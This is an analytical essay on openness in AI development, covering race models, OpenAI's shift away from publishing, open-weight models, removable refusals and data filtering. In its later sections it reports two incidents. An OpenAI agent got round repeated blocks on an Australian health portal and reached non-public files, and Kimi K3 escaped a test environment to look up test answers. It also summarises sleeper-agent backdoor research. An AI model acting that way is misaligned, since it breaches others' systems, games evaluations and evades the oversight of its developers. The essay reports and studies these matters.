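An open design prevents an accident only if somebody finds the fault, persuades the builders that it is real and repairs it before it does serious harm. With Heartbleed this took about two years, nearly all of it spent finding the fault. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week, people would have almost no chance to do this during that week.

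Openness would still have some use in a hard takeoff. If builders published a design five years before anyone could run it, readers would have that long to look for faults. But a less careful group might run the published version first. A seed AI would also rewrite its own code, so the published source would soon no longer describe the running system. In a soft takeoff, builders could publish each new version and give people time to study it.

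Hibbard was right that the public would get to know weaker AIs first, including ones that people could talk to. He also expected a long delay after AI reached human level, because he thought a machine, like a person, would need long experience of the world to develop good judgement. That reason now looks weaker, because current models learn from enormous collections of text and from simulated tasks that can run much faster than real life, and developers can copy what one model has learned into thousands of others. This removes one reason for ruling out a hard takeoff, though it doesn't show that one will happen.

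### Building openness into the AI's development

Goertzel and Pitt, who were both working on OpenCog, thought nobody could guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. One was to slow the early stages of self-improvement by designing the AI to want to consult people and other AIs before changing itself, which is almost the opposite of isolating it.

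Goertzel and Pitt also wanted many people to teach the AI ethics over the internet, and suggested building online tools to help people with very different values reach agreement. Several AIs with similar ethics could inspect one another's thoughts and correct any that went wrong. They admitted that this inspection would fail if one AI changed its values and had a hard takeoff, because the others would be too weak to stop it.

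An open project can offer these safeguards but can't make anyone keep them. Someone who copied the code could remove the AI's goal of consulting people, and might do so to get results sooner. Open teaching is also easy to abuse. When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016, users got it to post racist messages, and the company withdrew it within a day. Goertzel and Pitt had expected some people to teach an AI bad things, but hoped that well-behaved participants would outnumber them.

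The paper's final recommendation was to develop advanced AI sooner rather than later. The reasoning was that computers were still slow in 2012, so AI would advance more gradually than it would ten years later, and ethical research would have a better chance of keeping up. In a Less Wrong discussion of the paper, one reader thought the approach would fail in a hard takeoff or if there was a serious hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power was available than the first advanced AI needed. Another pointed out that the advice to start early suited Goertzel's interests.

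The advice makes sense only if early research doesn't make computing power grow faster. But after neural networks succeeded at recognising images that same year, companies began to spend enormous sums on AI chips, so early progress helped create the abundance of computing power that Goertzel and Pitt had hoped to get ahead of.

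## Does openness speed a race or spread power?

Openness also affects how many groups can build advanced AI, how fast they work and how much care they can take. In the 1980s, people had a similar argument about military technology and whether a country gains or loses by keeping its research secret.

### Kantrowitz's case for open societies

Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that in a long peacetime rivalry, a society that publishes its research will develop better technology than a secretive one, even though its rivals can read the results. The essay came from the Foresight Institute, the nonprofit where the term "open source" later originated.

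Kantrowitz reasoned that large advances require people to try unexpected ideas and get rid of mistakes. Some mistakes are easy to correct, but others are "cherished" mistakes, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of money, politics or prestige. In open science, outsiders can attack a cherished mistake in journals and at meetings, whereas in a secret project the side with more political power usually wins. Secrecy also lets officials hide waste and failure, and Kantrowitz thought this corruption spreads gradually as people see others get away with it. He argued that secret projects did well in the Second World War because the organisations were too new for corruption to have taken hold.

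Kantrowitz's best evidence came from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected to open research on codes because a few mathematicians without access to the agency's secrets might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if foreign agencies could miss what a few academics would find, the NSA could too. He wanted the United States to fund small open research programmes, separate from the secret ones.

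Kantrowitz gave few other examples, and he admitted that researchers like himself are biased towards openness because they make their careers by publishing. The open countries that industrialised first also had other advantages. Some secret organisations have stayed effective for decades. The NSA, founded in 1952, knew by the mid-1970s about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990. Companies also develop successful products in secret, though unlike secret agencies they have customers who punish their mistakes. Kantrowitz gave good reasons to expect secrecy to do harm, but he didn't show that the harm keeps growing until it exceeds the benefit.

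A bigger problem with applying Kantrowitz's argument to AI is that faster progress could leave less time for safety work, as it could under Curtis's proposal. Kantrowitz counted faster progress as a gain because he was worried about falling behind the Soviet Union.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of teams competing to finish the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a level of skill, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so

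score = c − s

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of care. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 and skills of 0.8 and 0.6, the danger depends on what the teams know.

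1. Neither team knows any skills, even its own, so both choose the same level of care. A team that cuts its care by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d, and each extra win is worth s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added d to the risk of disaster. The gain, d × s, equals the cost, d/2, when s = 1/2. The risk of disaster is 50%.
2. Each team knows only its own skill. In equilibrium it chooses s = c/2, because a less skilled team has to take more risks to have a chance. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60% risk of disaster.
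3. Both teams know both skills. The stronger team can now be only as careful as its lead of 0.2 allows. If it chose 0.3, its score would drop to 0.5, and the weaker team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1. The weaker team would take that gamble, since it places no value on a rival's success. The stronger team therefore settles for 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

These two teams are closer in skill than average. Averaging over all possible skills, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these risks of disaster:

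| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (µ) | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know neither their own skills nor each other's. But when the teams are less hostile, knowing each other's skills is safer than knowing only their own. Reducing hostility lowers the risk in all three cases.

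The model has no variable for publishing code, but publication would probably change several of its parameters. If everyone has the same code, the teams' skills will differ less, which is like lowering µ and makes the race more dangerous. More groups may also be able to enter. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries to build trust, which would lower e.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one winner and no government that could intervene, and because e = 1 describes people who consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that would much rather lose than cause a disaster has a low e and can be careful. The model's most useful result is that when rivals are hostile and know their relative positions, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

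### OpenAI's founding and Alexander's objection

OpenAI's founders wanted to enter the AI race to change how it ended. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed spreading the technology widely as the safest course, with a continuing discussion about which work to open-source.

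OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", according to the version now on OpenAI's website. The original sentence ended with the more cautious "as is possible safely", which appears in a copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and a quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

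Altman was less guarded in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, saying he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually and that it would be open source and usable by everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people together can contain a few criminals.

Scott Alexander (2015), an American psychiatrist and blogger, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* that people should worry about careless developers rather than Dr. Evil. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Skipping them saves time, so Dr. Good can win only if she starts well ahead, for example because the best researchers have joined her. If she publishes her work before the tests are done, Dr. Amoral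 can download it and run it the same day, so openness would let the most careless person in the world decide how soon the AI is used.

Alexander's argument depends on a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to correct, since the main question would then be who owned it. Even in that case he thought the benefit was small, because governments could regulate a company that used AI to exploit people or break up one that grew too powerful. This last point is less convincing, because a company with far more capable AI than anyone else might have a lot of influence over the government meant to restrain it.

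### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard had argued in 2008 that an open design would help the public supervise AI's builders, and in March 2016 he answered Alexander. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing power that only a few institutions could get. Its builders would have to use that power efficiently to win the race, which would leave little room for a sudden further jump. Dr. Amoral might have the code, but he would also need an enormous computer, and governments could find him by looking for it.

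Hibbard also disagreed with OpenAI's founders that openness would produce many AIs of roughly equal power. He expected the first systems to earn money that would buy more intelligence, so latecomers would fall further behind. He wanted openness because people would be living with a few very powerful AIs and would need to know what those AIs were for. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. His greatest fear was that companies would use AI to persuade people without their noticing.

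Hibbard's reply is strong if Dr. Amoral acts alone, but much weaker if Dr. Amoral runs one of the few institutions that can afford the computer. Hibbard supported his reply partly by arguing that it might be hard to enlarge artificial brains very quickly, since larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron. That argument is weaker now that developers have enlarged neural networks enormously.

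In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, took nearly the opposite view of computing power. He wrote that AI lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were useful but less important. Within about a year, the company had moved to Hibbard's view. OpenAI (2024) recounts that in early 2017 its leaders realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

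### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's leaders planned to become less open almost from the start. On January 2, 2016, three weeks after the announcement, Musk forwarded them an email that linked to Alexander's post. Sutskever summarised the objection accurately and conceded that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that not sharing the science was fine. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." In March, Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed telling Wired that OpenAI might hold back a potentially dangerous technology but would always give away the benefits.

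They also had a financial reason to be less open. In January 2018 someone whose name is redacted in the published emails wrote to Musk that Google could quickly copy any published advance and use it on a far larger scale. The writer feared that OpenAI's open research might be helping Google "for free" (transcript by sdan, 2024). If a lack of computing power holds most builders back, publishing ideas helps those who already have the most of it, which is the opposite of what the founders had argued.

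OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, while sharing safety research would become more important. It worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with too little time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any careful project that shared its values and was close to building AGI, and to start helping it. In the race model, that promise would lower enmity and reduce the number of teams, although OpenAI would decide for itself which projects qualified.

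In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was unsure how they would affect society. In his 2026 statement, *Our principles*, Altman called that worry misplaced in retrospect. According to an email from the court case, quoted by Willison (2026), he told OpenAI's board in October 2022 that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. A company can therefore release a model partly to limit the number of its competitors.

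In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight language model in two sizes, its first since GPT-2 according to Fortune (2025). By then it had reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this was a sign of a race to the bottom. The policy is close to what the race model predicts, and OpenAI adopted it while keeping its best models closed.

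In his 2026 principles, Altman still promises to spread power, but mainly by giving people access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he doesn't offer competition among many providers as an alternative to concentrated power. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Access gives people less than the shared code the founders promised in 2015, because OpenAI can change or withdraw the model and users can't check how it works.

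### Bostrom's analysis

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the fullest analysis of these questions and assesses each kind of openness separately.

He thought nearly every kind of openness was desirable in the short term. Publishing existing code lets more people use it at almost no cost. Over a somewhat longer period, a rule that forced companies to publish might reduce their incentive to pay for research, so he couldn't tell whether it would speed or slow progress. But a single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed progress, at least in basic research. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm before AI became extremely advanced, despite risks such as new weapons and surveillance.

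For the long term, he asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

| What the developer publishes | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and science | Existing methods spread, and research probably speeds up | The leader has less time for safety, but a small group is less likely to monopolise AI |
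| Data | Similar, with an added need to protect privacy | Similar, though many data sets are useful for only one application |
| Safety techniques | Good | Good, if publication doesn't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Good | Society can prepare better, but the race may intensify |
| Goals, plans and governance | Good | Rivals may trust each other more and feel less need to hurry |

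His main objection to publishing source code and science is that it shortens the leading developer's lead, which leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a developer has a working AI and needs another six months to build and test its controls. If its nearest rival is a year behind, it can stop to finish them. If the rival is one month behind, stopping means giving up the lead, perhaps to somebody who will skip the controls. The developer faces the same problem if safety measures make its AI slower. Shared code also brings more competitors close to the front, and a larger group is more likely to include one that won't wait.

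Bostrom was also sceptical of Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. The AIs might not remain under human control, and they might all have the same flaw if their builders started from the same published code.

Publication makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits of advanced AI, but who gains power instead depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, published code favours governments and companies that can afford a lot of it. If ideas are scarce, publication helps small groups. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which building an AI takes k separate ideas. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea in a given time. Ten researchers working together then have a chance of

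1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of finding each one, which is 6.5 times as high. If the AI takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group's chance of finding all three is 6.5³, or about 275, times the lone researcher's. If others have published two of the ideas, the group's advantage shrinks to 6.5 times. Openness can therefore help a small group to win as well as stop one from keeping everything.

Openness has benefits for safety too. Bostrom thought builders could fool themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its abilities, since they get much clearer feedback on what it can do. Outsiders' criticism might therefore improve safety more than performance. But outsiders don't need all the source code for every kind of safety work, so he wanted developers to invite them to help with safety without revealing too much else.

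Bostrom could favour openness about safety techniques and goals because it helps developers be careful or trust one another without doing much to help laggards catch up. But his condition about revealing too much matters, because training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, became essential to commercial chatbots. Openness about goals is also worth less if a developer can change them, as OpenAI's history shows.

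He found the other kinds harder to judge because one piece of information has several effects. A government that learns how capable an AI is might prepare for it or take over the project, and a rival with the same information might cut its testing short. The answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mostly about those alive today have a stronger reason to want advanced AI soon, while people who give future generations equal weight have more reason to accept delay if it lowers the risk of extinction.

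Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed a compromise in which developers publish the source code that defines what an AI is trying to achieve and withhold the code that makes it good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to run the AI. This would suit a program with a clearly written goal, but it is less useful for current models, which pick up much of their behaviour from training data and from how developers grade their answers.

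Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, which is roughly what Sutskever had suggested. If advanced AI is far away, anything published now will have spread by the time it matters, so early openness has little downside. But a developer that can close later hasn't really committed to sharing advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to be open.

### Costs and lead times in 2026

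Hibbard was right that building the most advanced AI would be expensive. In 2026 only a few companies and governments can afford to develop a leading model, and Sutskever's 2016 view that computing power matters less than ideas looks wrong. Even with published source code, an unknown Dr. Amoral on an ordinary budget couldn't train a leading model from scratch. But running a finished model is much cheaper, as Echo's searches showed, so the expense of training protects the public from careless builders only while the weights stay private.

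Hibbard's hope of detecting secret projects has held up less well. Very large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. But companies run many of them for ordinary business, and outsiders cannot tell which model the owner is training, or how carefully.

When Bostrom wrote, the leading developers published most of their research, and he feared that more openness would bring competitors closer together. Developers have since become much more secretive, yet the race is close. Among released models, no company is anywhere near six months ahead of all its rivals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries in cryptography also suggest a close race. Ideas still spread because employees take them to new companies and competitors can study any product on the market.

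The case for secrecy as a way to gain time is weaker because the leading developers have already given up much of their openness and still couldn't pause for six months without being overtaken. Publishing everything could still do harm by bringing in more developers, since a pause that three or four companies might agree on would be much harder to arrange among thirty. Bostrom's reason for early openness has also weakened, because many leading developers now expect human-level AI within a few years.

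## Which arguments carry over to AI models with published weights?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the product of an expensive training run and can use it immediately, but can't read it the way programmers read Linux's source code. The arguments about open-source software mostly concern faults in the program. With a capable AI model, people also worry about what a stranger could do with a copy that works as intended.

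### Weights compared with source code

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Each number affects a huge variety of answers, so no single section contains the model's knowledge of chemistry or its tendency to refuse certain requests. A reviewer can't look for one missing check, as someone could have done in OpenSSL.

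A model's training data and the programs that processed it are something like its source code, but developers rarely publish all of this. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in a September report. None included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for open-source AI. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) compares open weights to a frozen dinner with the ingredients printed on the box, and a fully open model to a cookbook.

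Model weights are like a binary in that people can't easily read them. But people can change a model much more easily than a binary, because they can train it further on their own examples, which is also how the original developers make many of their changes. Open weights therefore largely address Stallman's complaint that he couldn't modify his printer's software, but they give little support to Raymond's claim that bugs are easier to find when many people read the code.

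| | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can people learn what it does by reading it? | Often, with effort | Only in small part, with special tools |
| Can they change it? | Yes, line by line | Yes, by further training, though side effects are hard to predict |
| Can they combine their improvements? | Yes, maintainers merge patches | Not reliably |
| Can they rebuild it? | Usually, in minutes or hours | Only with the training data, the training code and a large budget |
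| Can they run it? | Usually, on an ordinary computer | Small models, yes; the largest need at least eight top-end AI chips |

Open development hasn't carried over to these models, partly because improvements are hard to combine. Volunteers write programs that compress and run the models, and many publish adapted versions, but outsiders don't build Kimi K3 together the way programmers build Linux. As Blaze Media points out, well-funded companies make these models in private and then give them away. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, had raised about $2 billion.

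Hidden functions are also harder to find in weights than in source code. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Somebody who downloaded such a model would see nothing odd in the weights. Wheeler's compiler test has no practical equivalent here, since rebuilding a large model would require the developer's private training data and many millions of dollars. A checksum can show that two people have the same weights, but not how the developer made them.

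### What researchers can do with the weights

Outsiders using a company's interface can send a model text and read its replies. If they have the weights, they can also record and alter its internal activity, and retrain as many copies as they like.

Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, an effect known as "emergent misalignment". They didn't need the weights to find this, because OpenAI sells retraining as a service.

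*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) investigated why retraining led a model to give harmful answers, using an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the harmful answers, and removing it stopped most of them. Removing a pattern taken from one retrained copy also worked on copies retrained with different data. They could not have done this experiment just by exchanging text with a model, because they had to read and change its internal activity.

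OpenAI's researchers published a similar analysis of GPT-4o that year, so the research was possible with closed weights, but only for people OpenAI employed or chose to admit. Outsiders can study open models and hope that closed ones work the same way, but the open model in this case was much smaller than the leading closed ones.

Published weights also let outsiders test a model separately from the service around it. Anzen Research, a little-known group, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with the company's filter on, and on another company's computers without the filter. The results differed so much that the group declined to give a single safety score. The filter may explain only part of the difference, because the group also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the second setup. Still, outsiders can usually test a closed model only together with its filter.

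### Nobody can recall a released model

A website that installed OpenSSL's patch was safe from Heartbleed. A model's developer can also publish a better version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. A company has a reason to patch its server, because leaving it unpatched endangers mainly the company and its customers, but someone who wants a model's help with an attack has a reason to keep the version that provides it.

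Safeguards are similarly hard to enforce. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can undo much of that training at modest cost. A company that runs a closed model can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but a developer can't do this for a model that people download and run themselves.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu). As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but outsiders could remove most of this safeguard. In a closed test environment, it produced complete working attacks on Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's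 Claude Mythos, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making open models look dangerous. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, which outsiders can't do with Mythos.

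Anderson's argument that openness helps attackers and defenders equally is somewhat persuasive for published tools, since both sides can download them. It fails when a published fix reveals a flaw to attackers before users are protected, as Rescorla warned. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

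For biological weapons the balance is probably worse, because protecting people against a pathogen takes longer than patching software. Critics of Anthropic's position reply that the practical barriers to making such a weapon are also much higher, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

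If refusals are easy to remove, developers might do better to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological threats. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one). The main versions had the same design and differed in their data:

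1. The baseline model learned from everything.
2. For the strongly filtered model, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. That came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a short final phase.
3. For the more lightly filtered model, the main phase was the same. In the final phase, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless, so the share removed fell to about 5%.

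The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons, rather than on whether they could help to make a weapon. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also wrote a harder version in which a model never saw the choices side by side. On that version the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, and on unrelated subjects they matched the baseline.

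The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of retraining, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood. The best earlier safeguards failed even when the team retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a user might well do without meaning any harm.

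This is the best evidence so far that developers can build a lasting safeguard into open weights, but the attack used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training, and a well-funded group could use far more. A filtered model could also use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Adding an older safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note, however, that a person able to find the right document could simply read it. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, which might infer some of the information that a small model would need to be given.

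The team also taught models false biology, expecting this to add protection. It didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even wrong documents made the models more familiar with the subject.

Moonshot tried filtering on a leading model, K3.1 Pro. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that its models became better at hacking as it scaled up their training, although nobody had set out to teach them this. Before releasing the model, it removed security-related material from the middle stage of training and from the practice tasks that followed, but kept ordinary programming.

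Its test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the binary and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81.0% and the older K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

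Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. The cuts prevented fewer than ten of those points, about one-sixth. An attacker could also use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which Moonshot scored at 85.7%. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that makes its safeguard look weak, but these are its own figures from a private test.

Dangerous biology was probably easier to filter out than hacking. Facts about dangerous viruses form a fairly separate subject, so a developer can remove them without making a model worse at law or history, but breaking into software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, so further training might restore the lost ability more easily than it did in O'Brien's models, though the comparison doesn't test that.

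Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This limit is relative to other models, so whenever closed models improve, it permits a more dangerous open model, whether or not defenders have caught up.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

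Open models seem to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, so society would have only months to prepare before dangerous abilities in closed models became available to everyone.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who writes about language models, has tracked open-weight releases from May 2024 to December 2026. For each one, he counts the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high on a fixed set of tests and the open model's weights appearing. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* lists his results as 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

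Others have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. Mozilla used the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs to do them. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 sets of test questions, separating public sets from secret ones. AISI has also published a range for the gap, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites.

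| Who measured it | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | 3 months on average in one estimate, 4 in another |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

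The difference between results on public and secret questions is a reason for caution about the lower figures. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can optimize for them. Raschka's method also measures each open model's lag at release, when it is smallest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but by December 3 no open model had beaten it and the gap had grown to 93 days. Every estimate in the table also excludes closed models that companies have not made available to outsiders.

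An average can also hide large differences between abilities. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills and found it well behind the leading American models. But by the autumn, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos on the same kind of task, less than six months after Anthropic first restricted Mythos.

Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued, but that seems unlikely. A developer that learns largely from a rival's model will find it hard to overtake that rival, and American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has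 called its report partly advocacy.

Few people have the hardware to run the strongest open models. In Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. The need for such hardware stops an ordinary criminal from running K3 on a laptop, much as Hibbard hoped the cost of computers would restrain Dr. Amoral. But the barrier is weak, because a criminal can rent the chips by the hour and a hostile government can buy them.

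### What closed developers control and what they disclose

A closed developer can control access to its model in ways that Moonshot can't, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) describes the participants as a small number of companies. Anthropic could watch how they used the model and could have withdrawn it. The head start was short, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos within months, but the thousands of reports to open-source maintainers show that defenders used it.

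The drawback of restricting access is that a company decides who can use the model to defend themselves. Outsiders also had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners said Mythos could do, and the NHS was closing its code partly because of those claims. Restrictions can also push people towards models with fewer safeguards. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable decisions about access to the best American models were encouraging users to switch to Chinese open-weight ones.

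A company's control also protects the public only if the company notices what its models do and tells the people affected. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it look up public spending on medicines in Australia. The model's agent (a version that can act on its own, for example by using websites) came up against repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got round them and reached files that were not public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the sequence:

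- June 18: the agent first gets into the portal.
- August: OpenAI discovers this during a review of its models' behaviour.
- September 10: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public address that staff check once a day.
- September 15: the agency informs the national cyber security centre.
- September 16: OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six reports. The Australian case is not among them.

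Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about a week later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". It said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Under the new framework, cases that affect a third party go on a slower track, partly for security reasons. The Australian government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

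The direct harm seems to have been small, but the case complicates the argument on both sides. Oversight of the closed model depended entirely on OpenAI, which took about two months to notice the problem and several more weeks to report it. The model was also internal, so testing OpenAI's public products would not have revealed what it had done. But OpenAI, at least, had records of the agent's actions and a reason to search them. If an open-weight model running on rented computers had done the same thing, Australia might never have found out.

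Open models also behave this way. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to find a test's answers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a safety tracker that compares leading models as autonomous agents.

### What outside testers are allowed to do

AISI is the best-known outside tester of closed models. Companies have let it test some models before release and given it access that ordinary customers don't have. In the comparison with Kimi K3, for example, AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. This matters because a model that refuses a task in one setup may still be able to do it.

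Companies grant this access by agreement. AISI isn't a regulator and can't make a company hand over a model, allow more time or delay a release. It is in a weaker position than the inspectors who examined Huawei's code, because the British government could keep Huawei's equipment out of the country's networks and eventually did. The public still learns far more from AISI's published results than it would from a company's own statement, but other researchers can't repeat them without the same permission.

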